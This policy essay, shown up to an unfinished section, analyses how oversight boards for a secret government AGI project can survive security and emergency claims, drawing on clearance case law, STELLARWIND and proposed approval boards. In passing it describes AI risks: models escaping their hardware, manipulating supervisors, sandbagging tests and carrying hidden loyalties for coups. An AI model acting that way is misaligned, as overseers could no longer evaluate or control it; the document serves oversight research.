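# Designing AGI Oversight Bodies That Keep Working Under Secrecy and Emergency Claims

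## The oversight problem in a secret government AGI project

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work. Private companies lead the effort to build it, but governments have begun to treat advanced AI as a matter of national security, and a government may eventually run or control the effort. This section calls such a government programme an AGI project. An oversight body is any board, office, court or committee whose job is to check the project from outside its chain of command.

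Many kinds of bodies already oversee intelligence agencies and weapons programmes, and all are weakened because the officials they oversee hold the secrets and set the timetable. When an overseer asks to see or approve something, these officials can make a security claim, that national security requires secrecy or an exemption from the rule, or an emergency claim, that there is no time for the normal procedure. Such claims are sometimes true, but the evidence for or against them is usually secret too, so the overseer has to take the word of the people it is supposed to check.

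### From contracts to a single programme

Government control of AI comes in degrees, and the milder ones already exist. In the mildest, an agency buys a company's models under a contract and negotiates the terms. In February 2026, such negotiations broke down publicly between the AI company Anthropic and the US Department of War, the administration's name for the Department of Defense. *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, by a former engineer at a leading AI company writing as jhallard, recounts that the department threatened to change Anthropic's terms of service using the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law for steering industry towards defence. The department then designated the company a supply-chain risk.

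Government ownership would go further, and in June 2026 President Trump told reporters that the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that remark and a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders for a one-time 50% tax on the stock of the largest AI firms. The firms would pay the tax in shares, giving a public fund votes and board seats. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, objected that nationalisation would speed up the merging of companies and the state.

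Some writers call this gradual build-up of government control "soft nationalisation". The companies stay in private hands while the government gains increasing say over what they build and who may use it. This makes oversight harder because the project has no visible start. A legislature that wants to attach an overseer to it has no founding statute to amend and no initial budget request to delay.

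The extreme case is a single centralised programme. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, asks how such a programme, under the direct control of the US government, could avoid building something catastrophically unsafe. She takes no position on whether it should exist. The idea has some official backing: in 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Hastings-Woodhouse also outlines a legal route that needs no formal nationalisation. On a literal reading, the Defense Production Act lets the executive compel companies to accept defence contracts and lets the president control the distribution of essential materials and facilities. A government that used both powers could absorb the supply of computing hardware and leave nobody else able to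 train a leading model. She notes that it is contested whether this would work without Congress or the courts.

A government AGI project could also arise from financial failure. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) proposes converting the two companies into national laboratories under democratic control if investors abandon them. That would at least require an open political decision.

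### Why the work would be secret, and how secrecy is organised

The strongest reason for secrecy is the risk of theft. Training produces a set of numbers, the model's weights, and whoever copies them has the system. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a finding by the research organisation RAND that companies may be unable to protect weights from a determined foreign state without government help, and she assumes that the project's data centres would have no connection to outside networks. Test results are sensitive too. A government that published how it measures a model's hacking ability would show adversaries which attacks it can and cannot detect. A project meant to beat a rival also has an obvious reason to hide its progress.

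Officials enforce such secrecy by controlling who may know what. A clearance is the executive's permission to see classified information up to a given level, normally granted after a background investigation. To see any particular information at that level, the holder must also need it for an assigned task. A special access programme further restricts access to a list of named people. Anyone not on the list, even with the highest clearance, is told nothing about the programme's contents and sometimes is not told that it exists.

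The executive grants security clearances, decides who needs to know, and keeps the list of people with access. An inspector who depends on these decisions can therefore lose access without anyone abolishing the inspector's office or disputing its legal powers. The same rules also restrict what the project's own staff can see. An engineer who helped build a system might not be allowed to read the government's assessment of it, despite being one of the people best placed to notice that the assessment is wrong.

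### An unsafe system, and a few people with sole use of it

Oversight of an AGI project must catch two dangers. The first is that the project builds a system it cannot control. Hastings-Woodhouse stresses that this could cause harm before any public release. A model could copy itself out of its hardware during training. Once staff use it internally, it could manipulate its supervisors or speed up AI research until people can no longer follow it. The technical staff would probably see the signs first, and their leaders might not want to hear about them. Tests can also mislead, because models can sometimes recognise a test and underperform on purpose. When results are ambiguous, a project that fears a rival has a motive to go ahead anyway.

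Her main remedy is the safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe for a particular use. Before each major step, the technical teams would have to present one to a board with the legal power to refuse approval. She concedes that nobody can yet write a full safety case for systems much more advanced than those of 2025, and concludes that the project would probably have to pause.

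The other danger is that the system works as intended but serves too few people. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) examines how a small group, or one person, could use AI to seize a state, and how to prevent it. Even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom may refuse an order. The paper argues that AI that can replace them removes that check. The replacements might be openly loyal to one leader, or have a hidden loyalty that someone trained into them. Alternatively, a few officials might have exclusive access to a system that outperforms human experts at strategy, hacking and weapons design. Forethought expects that officials could demand such access on security grounds, and in a classified programme that demand would sound routine.

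Forethought's scenarios assume AI far more capable than that of early 2025. They rest on arguments about incentives and capabilities, and no AI-enabled coup has yet occurred to test them against. But it seems to me hard to dispute that solving the technical safety problem does not reduce this danger, because an obedient system is what a usurper needs. This matters for every oversight design. An overseer looking for loss of control needs test results, safety cases and the views of dissenting engineers, while one looking for a power grab needs to know who used the system, for what, with how much computing power and with which safeguards switched off.

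Hastings-Woodhouse puts concentration of power outside the scope of her paper, though she asks others to take it seriously. She limits her board to technical safety as far as possible and leaves the strategic use of the system to others, partly to keep the board from gathering too much power. She lists internal power grabs among the crises a planning division should prepare for. But her board could approve every model correctly and still have no standing to object if three officials reserved the best one for themselves.

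The remedies also conflict, because protecting against theft favours giving few people access, which is what Forethought fears. It wants several independent parties to share the most capable systems, and security strong enough to stop senior executives as well as spies. It advises governments to avoid a single centralised project unless other risks make it necessary. Forethought's later and more tentative note, *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), considers how to keep any one country from controlling AGI and proposes a project that a coalition of mostly democratic states would own and govern.

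### The case against strong oversight

Oversight takes time. According to jhallard, the leading American companies overtake one another within weeks, and in early 2026 they were about seven months ahead of their Chinese competitors. A 30-day halt for review would use up roughly a seventh of that lead if development actually stopped. In jhallard's thought experiment, the government wins every confrontation with a company but ends up owning one that has fallen behind, because clearances split the workforce, paperwork replaces initiative, and the most important researchers leave. The scenario concerns government control more than outside oversight, but another layer of approval could plausibly have the same effect.

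Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) similarly warns that the administration's limits on releasing and exporting models threaten to slow American innovation and help Chinese rivals. Since the executive itself set those limits, the objection applies to any restriction, regardless of who imposes it.

Forethought's note on an international project lists weaker information security among the drawbacks of adding participants, along with bureaucracy that could cause the project to fall behind or to blunder into losing control of its AI. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that any technical employee be able to halt a training run, but she recognizes that a saboteur could pose as a worried engineer, so she would require senior approval for a halt of more than about an hour. The James Madison Institute warns that a regulatory choke point will become a political tool for whichever administration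 inherits it. The institute is also worried about concentrated power, but it recommends fewer regulatory gates rather than more.

These objections apply more strongly to some forms of oversight than to others. Reviewing access records afterward delays nothing, while requiring a vote before every large training run might cause long delays. Most overseers could also do their work without having a copy of the model weights, which are the most valuable thing to steal. The argument about rivals is harder to answer. Hastings-Woodhouse replies that a race to build an uncontrollable system is not worth winning. That is true, but a government that believes its rival is close behind and careless will not see delay as obviously safer.

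### Advising, auditing, publishing and blocking

Oversight bodies differ most in what they can do when the project's leaders disagree with them. An adviser can only state its objections. During the Manhattan Project, a panel of four physicists advised the Interim Committee, which advised the president on nuclear energy, and the physicists' recommendations were not binding. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees the Energy Department's nuclear weapons sites, is a stronger adviser. The department must give the board access to those sites and respond to its recommendations, although it may reject them.

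Auditors can find out what happened in a project. A 1978 law lets inspectors general inside federal agencies examine records, issue subpoenas and investigate whistleblower complaints. The Government Accountability Office tracks public spending for Congress, and in 2021 it reported on the government's programme to develop Covid-19 vaccines. Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that either has the expertise to assess how an AGI project handles risk, and suggests a special inspector general to do this.

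Publishing findings is a separate oversight power. The Defense Department must send Congress its inspector general's findings twice a year and make them public within 60 days, leaving out material whose release might threaten national security. A security claim could therefore keep findings from the public. The power to block an activity is rarer. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can refuse to license a nuclear power plant, and Hastings-Woodhouse wants Congress to give her proposed board a comparable power over the training and internal use of large models.

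One body may hold several of these powers, but having one does not guarantee having the others. A board with a veto may know only what project officials choose to show it, and an auditor may know everything about the project but have no right to tell anyone. Officials can also defeat an adviser by not acting on the advice, but if the law requires a board's consent, officials who obey the law cannot proceed without it.

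### What exists in the United States in December 2026

The United States has not announced a centralised AGI project of the kind Hastings-Woodhouse describes. Its main means of examining advanced models before release is Executive Order 14409 (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026, two months after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusual hacking ability.

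Section 3 gave the Treasury, the Department of War and Homeland Security 60 days to build a review system. The Department of War was to act through the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, and Homeland Security through its cybersecurity agency, CISA. The departments had to consult several White House officials and the Commerce Department's standards institute. One of the system's two parts is a classified benchmarking process that measures the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and sets the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes that determination after consulting other officials, and the agencies share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

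The other part is a voluntary framework. A developer may ask whether its model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", and help choose those partners. The order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance. It also creates no enforceable rights, so neither developers nor the public could sue under it to make the agencies follow their own procedure.

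The executive order does not require any report to Congress or the public. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, notes that it provides no unclassified summaries for Congress, no role for the Government Accountability Office and no route through freedom-of-information requests. She adds that developers without clearances may not learn how their own models scored, and that the administration told the Commerce Department's civilian testing centre to stop publishing its model assessments. Intelligence agencies still have their existing duties to the congressional intelligence committees, and Congress can still ask questions or legislate.

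The review also covers only cyber capabilities, which leaves out most of what Hastings-Woodhouse worries about. Hacking is among the abilities that Forethought fears in the hands of a few, but measuring a model's hacking ability does not show who has sole use of the model or whether it has a hidden loyalty. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies further gaps: developers may decline to take part, the criteria may be too tight, and 30 days may be too short to find the risks. It also describes a presidential memorandum of 5 June, separate from the document governing the review, that directs the national security agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their own staff.

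Observers disagree about how voluntary the arrangement is. An article in Just Security argued that it had to be voluntary because the order invokes no statute that would support compulsory licensing, and courts would quickly block licensing imposed without one. But on 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public access, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the action more narrowly, as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. It received approval for a broad launch in July. The Center for American Progress, an advocacy organisation critical of the administration, calls the result de facto licensing.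 Even on a more charitable reading, the executive showed that it could hold back a model without using the order.

The agencies finished the framework in early August, and the White House decided to show it only to participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Outsiders know about it only through leaks. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, defines neither phrase clearly, and exempts open models, whose weights anyone can download. Officials from several parts of the administration review the models, which stay in high-security environments during the review, with detailed logs of who uses them.

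Someone investigating exclusive access would want logs of that kind as evidence, but Axios did not report that any outside body had a right to read them. Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible. That makes the review quicker and the tested model more like the final product, but it also means the review misses the months of training and internal use when Hastings-Woodhouse thinks serious trouble could start. A month later, Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) reported that the framework had no public standard for reporting incidents.

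In October, two Democratic senators wrote to the administration to ask how much industry had influenced the framework (Gold, 2026, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*). The text was still unpublished a week later, on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asked which models it covered, who had access to it and whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

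## How a security or emergency claim disables an overseer

The White House kept its AI framework from outsiders by not publishing it. An executive has stronger means against an overseer with a statute, a budget and a right to ask questions. It can classify the subject, leave the overseer off the access list, revoke a clearance, dismiss members or leave seats empty, rely on a secret legal opinion, act before anyone can review the action, and ask the courts to defer. These means rest on different legal powers, so a safeguard against one may not work against another.

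### Classification and the access list

Presidents set the rules for classification by executive order, relying mainly on their constitutional role as commander-in-chief. President Obama's 2009 order forbids classifying information to conceal lawbreaking or avoid embarrassment, but the executive branch largely enforces that rule itself. Anyone can sue for a document under the Freedom of Information Act, and a judge may read it in private to check the classification, but judges usually defer to the agency and the suits take years. Congress has a better tool, because it can order a report and require an unclassified version.

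An overseer with a clearance can still read classified documents unless the programme's access list excludes it. Presidents claim the power to draw up such lists from the same constitutional source. A statute can give a named office a right of access, but often with an exception. The defense secretary, for example, may cite national security to stop an investigation by the department's inspector general, provided Congress receives an explanation. That exception could cover nearly everything worth investigating in an AGI project.

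### Revoking a clearance

Thomas Egan worked as a labourer at a submarine refit base in Bremerton, Washington, and lost his job when the Navy denied him a clearance. He appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' complaints about dismissal. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the board could check whether the job required a clearance and whether the Navy had followed its own procedures, but not whether the denial was justified. Justice Blackmun reasoned that predicting whether someone will betray secrets is a judgement for trained officials, and that the president's power to control access to such secrets comes from the Constitution.

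Egan concerned what Congress had authorised one board to do, but government lawyers have since treated it as a broader rule that courts may not review clearance decisions. Blackmun wrote that courts hold back in such matters "unless Congress specifically has provided otherwise". Congress could therefore try to write a law that lets a court review the revocation of an AGI overseer's clearance and preserves the overseer's access during the review. A president would probably contest such a law.

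Federal appeals courts have both extended and limited the doctrine. The Federal Circuit (2013) extended it to jobs that an agency labels sensitive even though they involve no classified information. The two workers in that case were an accounting technician and a specialist at a military grocery store. Bloomberg Law's *Former DHS Worker’s Appeal of Security Clearance Review Denied* (2026) reported that the Seventh Circuit ruled against a former Homeland Security employee in April 2026, but held that Egan limits what courts may review without taking away their jurisdiction. That leaves courts some room to hear claims that do not challenge a security judgement. In Webster v. Doe (1988), the Supreme Court allowed a dismissed CIA employee to bring constitutional claims because Congress had not clearly barred them.

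This matters when a president revokes clearances as a punishment. In March 2025 President Trump ordered every department to revoke the clearances of a list of people that included Joe Biden, Kamala Harris, Liz Cheney and Mark Zaid, a lawyer who represents whistleblowers, according to the ACLU of D.C.'s *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President* (2026). The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) describes other orders that stripped clearances from lawyers at four firms whose past clients and causes the president disliked, and shut the firms out of government contracts and buildings. All four firms won in court. In December 2025 the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) also sided with Zaid, finding that the government had likely used summary revocation to penalise him for representing its opponents.

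Zaid's victory shows how little an overseer might gain from winning in court. The injunction protected only him, although the president had targeted 14 other people, according to PBS's *Judge blocks Trump effort to strip security clearance from attorney*. Foretek's *DOJ To Appeal Reinstatement Of Clearance For Mark Zaid* (2026) reported that the government obeyed but left open the possibility of revoking the clearance again for new reasons. The government also appealed, and at a hearing in May 2026 its lawyers argued that courts cannot review a revocation whatever the reason for it, according to Law360's *Mark Zaid v. Executive Office of the President, et al*. The appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, appears not to have ruled by early December. In August, Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary, announced that he would sue over his own clearance, according to the Associated Press' *Former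 Air Force Secretary says he'll sue Trump administration* (2026).

If the government's argument succeeds, a president could remove a cleared overseer for asking an awkward question, and no court could examine the motive. Even if the argument fails, Zaid will have gone without his clearance for about nine months. AI develops so quickly that an overseer shut out for that long would miss most of what there was to oversee.

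### Empty seats, secret opinions and acting first

Presidents derive the power to dismiss board members from Article II of the Constitution, which gives them the executive power. They can also leave a seat empty by not nominating anyone, which doesn't require them to invoke any power, and a board that falls below its quorum can no longer lawfully act. Limits on removal and rules that keep members in office until a successor arrives can help prevent this if the courts uphold them.

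A secret legal opinion can change what a statute means for everyone inside a programme without outsiders knowing. The attorney general has advised other departments on the law since 1789, and now does so mostly through the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (OLC). By custom, OLC opinions bind the rest of the executive branch, and prosecutors are very unlikely to charge an official who relied on one. Congress can require officials to hand over such opinions, and other government lawyers can find the mistakes in them if they are allowed to read them. Lawsuits are slower. In July 2009, more than three years after the surveillance programme described later in this section became public, the National Security Archive was still suing for the legal opinions behind it, as its *National Security Inspectors General Release Critique of Warrantless Surveillance Program* (2009) shows.

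The executive can often act first without special authority, because an action goes ahead if no court has yet forbidden it. Sometimes even a court's prohibition fails to prevent the action. Law360's *DC Circ. Judges Clash Over Fate Of Deported Venezuelans* reported that in September 2026 the D.C. Circuit was still hearing arguments over Venezuelans whom the government had deported after a judge told it not to. The executive can also act before its own procedures are in place. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) points out that the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models before the classified testing process in the June order could have been ready.

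A court can order the government to try to bring deported people back, but it can do much less once somebody has copied a model's weights or used the model to break into a rival's network. Requiring prior consent for something the action needs, such as money or a second person's authorisation code, makes it harder to act before a court can intervene.

### What courts do with a security claim

Even when a dispute reaches a judge, the executive can withhold the evidence. The state secrets privilege took its modern form in United States v. Reynolds (1953). An Air Force bomber had crashed in Georgia in 1948 while testing secret electronic equipment, and the widows of three civilian engineers sued and asked for the accident report. The Air Force refused to show it even to the judge.

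The Supreme Court upheld the refusal and set out a procedure. The head of the department must personally consider the matter and make a formal claim. The judge then decides whether there is a reasonable danger that disclosure would expose military secrets, and examines the claim more closely when the other side badly needs the evidence. If the judge finds such a danger, the evidence stays secret however badly the other side needs it. The justices never read the report. In 2000, the daughter of one of the engineers found the declassified report, which described poor maintenance and revealed nothing significant about the secret equipment.

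Judges can resist by insisting on reading the document in private. Congress can probably go further and limit the state secrets privilege by statute, because the Court in Reynolds treated the privilege as a rule of evidence, and in 1980 Congress wrote procedures for handling secrets in criminal trials. Such a statute has to be explicit, though. In FBI v. Fazaga (2022), the justices declined to read a surveillance statute as displacing the privilege.

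Besides withholding evidence, the executive can ask judges to trust its conclusions. Two courts gave opposite answers in 2026 about the Pentagon's decision to blacklist Anthropic as a supply chain risk. One of them, the D.C. Circuit, refused in April to suspend the designation, citing an active military conflict, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026). In September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority accepted that an AI model with tight restrictions might shut down in the middle of a military operation. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, quoted in ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), dissented because she did not think the statute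 covered a contractor that enforces its restrictions openly and honestly.

A month earlier, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California had struck down a parallel designation under a different law. In her order, *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), she called the government's record "slim". She accepted that judges owe deference on national security, but she examined the evidence and the motive and concluded that officials wanted to make an example of the company. Even Thayer (2026), a critic of her ruling, agreed in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that the phrase "national security" cannot end judicial review. In October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, which was still open in November, according to Krumins and Ligon (2026) in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

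Anthropic could afford to litigate, and its quarrel with the Pentagon took place largely in public. An oversight board inside a classified programme would have neither advantage.

*Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided on 20 February 2026, is the clearest recent case of a court declining to defer. President Trump had declared national emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits and imposed tariffs under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a 1977 law that gives presidents wide economic powers in an emergency. Six justices held that the act does not authorise tariffs at all, while Justices Kavanaugh, Thomas and Alito dissented. Chief Justice Roberts disclaimed any special competence in foreign affairs (quoted in Padfield, 2026, *A Legal Analysis of the Supreme Court's Tariff Ruling*) and said the Court was only doing its ordinary job.

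The majority only had to decide what a public statute allowed, which it could do without secret facts and without ruling on whether the emergencies were real. Ilya Somin, a law professor who worked on one of the cases, considers it unresolved how far courts should defer to a president's claim that an emergency exists, according to the Cato Institute. The importers also had an obvious injury to complain of, yet the government had still collected the tariffs for about a year by the time of the ruling.

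A court could use the same method on an AGI project. Judges would not need a clearance to decide whether the Defense Production Act lets a president take over the supply of computing hardware, because that is a question about a statute. They would be far less willing to judge a claim that a rival is three months from AGI.

### STELLARWIND, 2001 to 2007

The surveillance programme that President George W. Bush authorised in October 2001 combined most of these means. Its code name, STELLARWIND, became public only years later. Congress eventually ordered five inspectors general to investigate, and their *Unclassified Report on the President's Surveillance Program* (2009) gives the findings they could make public.

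The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) of 1978 generally required the government to get an order from a special secret court before intercepting communications inside the United States for intelligence purposes. After the attacks of 11 September, the White House asked the NSA's director, Michael Hayden, what he could do with more authority. The resulting programme let the agency intercept international calls and emails without a court order when it had reason to believe that one party was linked to al-Qaeda. Documents released since then show that the same presidential authorisation covered other activities, including the bulk collection of phone and internet records.

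Bush renewed the authorisation about every 45 days, each time finding that an extraordinary emergency continued. The CIA wrote a threat assessment to support each renewal, though at first its analysts did not know what the assessments were for. The CIA director's chief of staff added a closing paragraph, originally supplied by a senior White House official, which said that terrorists had the ability and the intention to attack again. If agency lawyers thought an assessment made a less than compelling case for renewal, they sent it back for more threat information. Staff came to call the assessments the "scary memos". No CIA director refused to sign one. The threat was real, and the analysts said they had overwhelming evidence of it, but under this procedure officials looked only for reasons to continue.

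The president personally decided which people outside operations could know about the programme. Attorney General John Ashcroft learned of it on the day he certified it as lawful. Until May 2003 the only OLC lawyer with access was John Yoo. His superior, Jay Bybee, never got access and learned from the press that Yoo had worked on it. Ashcroft asked to bring in his deputy and his chief of staff, and the White House refused. Four members of Congress received the first briefing. From January 2002 to January 2006 the presiding judge was the only judge on the surveillance court who knew. No terrorism prosecutor knew until mid-2004, so nobody with the right experience could work out whether the government had to disclose any of the material to defendants.

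Yoo wrote his first opinion on the programme after it had begun. He argued that FISA could not restrict the president's power to conduct searches that protect the nation. FISA waives the need for a court order for 15 days after a declaration of war, which suggests that Congress meant the law to apply in wartime, but Yoo did not mention this provision. He also left out Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer, the 1952 case in which the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War, and he described some of the secret activities inaccurately. Few people could have noticed these problems. Jack Goldsmith, who took over OLC in October 2003, recalls in his memoir *The Terror Presidency* that before he arrived even the NSA's own lawyers could not see the analysis.

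The errors came to light because two more lawyers gained access. Patrick Philbin replaced Yoo as adviser on the programme and persuaded the vice president's counsel to give Goldsmith access too. The two found that the opinions did not support everything the NSA was doing, and they brought in the new deputy attorney general, James Comey. On 4 March 2004 Ashcroft agreed with their concerns. He went into hospital that evening, which left Comey in charge.

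Vice President Cheney answered with an emergency claim, telling Comey that refusing to recertify the programme would put thousands of lives at risk. On 10 March the White House counsel, Alberto Gonzales, and the chief of staff, Andrew Card, took the renewal to Ashcroft's hospital room. Ashcroft repeated his legal objections and pointed out that Comey now held the attorney general's powers. Bush renewed the programme anyway the next morning. Gonzales certified it in place of the attorney general, and the new text included a claim that the president's powers as commander-in-chief overrode FISA.

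No law required the Justice Department's signature, so its refusal did not stop the surveillance. Comey decided not to tell the FBI to stop cooperating, after Goldsmith advised him that the president's reading of the law bound the whole executive branch. But Comey, Goldsmith and the FBI's director, Robert Mueller, prepared to resign, and Mueller told the president so in person. On 17 March Bush ended or changed the activities that the department considered unlawful. The warrantless interception of calls and emails continued, and in May Goldsmith and Philbin gave it a new legal basis in Congress's 2001 authorisation to use military force.

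The public knew none of this when it re-elected Bush that November. The *New York Times* revealed the interception in December 2005, after holding the story for about a year at the administration's request. One of its sources, a Justice Department lawyer named Thomas Tamm, later identified himself. Comey disclosed the hospital visit in Senate testimony in May 2007. By then the administration had placed the interception under surveillance court orders.

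Litigation achieved little. The Sixth Circuit dismissed a challenge in 2007 because the plaintiffs could not prove that the NSA had intercepted their communications, and the state secrets privilege kept them from finding out. An Islamic charity learned of its own surveillance from a classified document that the government sent it by mistake. It won damages in 2010 but lost on appeal because the government was immune from suit.

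The secrecy also harmed the programme. Too few working-level CIA staff had access for the agency to make full use of the intelligence, and FBI agents complained that leads lacked enough detail to act on. Hayden called the programme a success, but the Justice Department's inspector general found that it had generally played a limited role in the FBI's counterterrorism work. Ashcroft, Yoo, Card and others declined or did not answer the inspectors' requests for interviews. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *DOJ OIG Announces the Release of a Further-Declassified Version* records that further sections of the classified version became public only through litigation by the *New York Times*.

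### Whether law can bind an executive in an emergency

In *Political Theology* (1922), the German jurist Carl Schmitt defined the sovereign as whoever decides on the exception. He argued that legal rules presuppose a normal situation and that no legislature can list in advance every danger or every measure it might require. Somebody must therefore decide whether the situation is still normal, and that person also decides whether the rules apply. Schmitt later joined the Nazi party and defended Hitler's killings of 1934 as a higher form of justice. This shows what his argument can be used to justify, though it does not refute it.

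The American law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule reach a similar position for more practical reasons. In *Terror in the Balance* (2007), they argue that judges should defer in emergencies because the executive has better information and can act quickly, and there is little reason to expect judges to strike a better balance between security and liberty. In *The Executive Unbound* (2010), they add that law constrains modern presidents only weakly, and that the main constraints are elections, public opinion and the need to be believed.

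David Dyzenhaus, a legal philosopher in Toronto, defends the opposite view in *The Constitution of Law* (2006). He distinguishes a legal black hole, where officials act without any legal control, from a grey hole, where some procedure exists but is too weak to control them. He considers grey holes worse because they make official actions look legal. He thinks neither is inevitable, because legislatures can design bodies with the access and expertise to review security decisions, and judges can insist that officials give reasons that others can contest. Oren Gross, another legal scholar, proposes a middle position in which officials may break the law in an extreme case if they admit it openly and let the public decide whether to excuse or punish them.

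The renewal of 11 March 2004 only partly fits Schmitt's theory. The president decided that an emergency existed and that FISA did not apply, and his counsel told the Justice Department that the matter was closed. But Congress had foreseen war and made a rule for it, and the White House went to great lengths to get a signature that no law required. Gonzales later explained that the NSA and the private companies involved needed to know that the attorney general had approved. A president who depends on engineers, telephone companies and FBI agents cannot suspend the law alone if enough of them care what the law is, and Bush backed down within a week of the renewal. This check would be weaker in an AGI project if AI replaced those people, as Forethought fears.

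Posner and Vermeule can rightly point out that courts did almost nothing, and they can argue that the threat of resignations in an election year was political pressure. But the programme was still secret when Bush faced the voters in 2004, so voters could not provide the political check they rely on, and the public could not make the judgement that Gross's proposal needs. The case also weakens Posner and Vermeule's argument from information. The executive had plenty of information, but the White House kept it from the lawyers who could have used it, which made the legal analysis worse. The need for speed justified the programme better in its first months than in later years. When the interception moved under court orders, the White House said the new arrangement preserved the programme's speed and agility.

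Dyzenhaus's view fits what happened after Philbin and Goldsmith gained access, when legal argument changed a secret programme that the White House had called vital. It fits the previous two years badly, because Ashcroft's certifications and a surveillance court on which only one judge knew of the programme come close to what Dyzenhaus calls a grey hole. On balance, the case supports a conditional version of his position, because law restrained the executive to the extent that people who could read the opinions, and who still held their posts, were willing to object. Having such people is partly a matter of luck, but a statute can make it more likely.

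### Four questions for any design

The seven means attack four things that an overseer needs, and any proposed safeguard can be put to a survival test based on those four. The first part of the test is whether the overseer still has information after a security claim. Classification, the access list and the revocation of clearances all cut off that information. The Justice Department failed this part for two years, even though it was nominally certifying the programme every 45 days.

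An overseer also needs members who are able to act. Dismissals and unfilled vacancies reduce their number, and revoking a security clearance can have the same effect if a member can't do the job without one. When Attorney General John Ashcroft fell ill in March 2004, the Justice Department could keep refusing to certify the NSA's warrantless surveillance program only because a statute let his deputy act in his place.

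An overseer also needs to reach someone who can act on what it says, and secret opinions and judicial deference close off the usual routes. Comey and Mueller could speak to the president directly, and a threat by either to resign would have made news. A board of outside scientists would probably have neither advantage, so its statute would have to both name the people it may tell and protect it when it tells them.

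The last condition is that the default rule, which applies when the overseer is silent, blocked or absent, favours the overseer. An executive that acts first is relying on the default to favour the executive. The department met the other three conditions in March 2004 but still could not stop the renewal, because the programme could lawfully continue without the department's signature. The board overseeing an AGI project would face a similar problem if it received a safety case an hour before a training run, or never received one. The statute could treat the board's silence as consent or as refusal.

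## Boards that must approve each step, and who can dismiss their members

Under an approval board, a project legally needs the board's consent for each major step, so a project that never submits a safety case has no permission to start. Hastings-Woodhouse offers the most complete version of such a board for an AGI project. She does not discuss who could dismiss its members, and in June 2026 the Supreme Court made that a much harder problem for any board that can block a project.

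### What the board would decide

Congress would create the board by statute and require its members to be civilians with technical expertise. The board's main powers would be to approve or refuse both the training of a large model at a new level of computing power and the use of a finished model inside the project for particular kinds of research. Its members would have the same access to data centres, information and staff as on-site contractors.

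For each model, the technical team would need the board's consent before pre-training, the long phase in which a model learns from very large amounts of data. It would need consent again before post-training, when developers refine the model and add safety features, and again before anyone in the project used it. The board could allow some internal uses and forbid others. After that, the team would need consent whenever it wanted to give the model access to more systems, data or computing power.

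Each time, the team would present a safety case, including a plan for dangers that appear only after staff have begun using the model. A separate risk-monitoring team would estimate the probability of each bad outcome, so the board would not have to rely on the people asking for permission. The board would need a supermajority to let the team go ahead. A simple majority would be enough for lower-risk decisions that the board could reverse, such as approving a new way of testing models.

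The board would also decide how much risk is acceptable. Hastings-Woodhouse points to nuclear regulation, where a reactor's designers must show that they expect a large core meltdown less than once in 10,000 years. Engineers can estimate that frequency from known ways pumps and valves fail. She concedes that nobody has an established method for forecasting AI catastrophes, so the board's limit would depend largely on its members' judgement.

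The choice of members therefore matters, and good candidates may be scarce. She cites a survey of 111 AI experts, most of whom had not heard of basic concepts in catastrophic risk, and she expects the project to have hired many of the people who understand its models best. She suggests recruiting from the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, independent research groups such as METR and Redwood Research, and the Pentagon's weapons-testing offices.

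Even a well-chosen board could fall behind. If AIs doing research made development 30 times faster, people might need 30 times as many hours to review the work. She would therefore have the board approve the project's plan for automated research, with a hard limit on how much the project's own models may speed it up.

### Quick to stop, slow to restart

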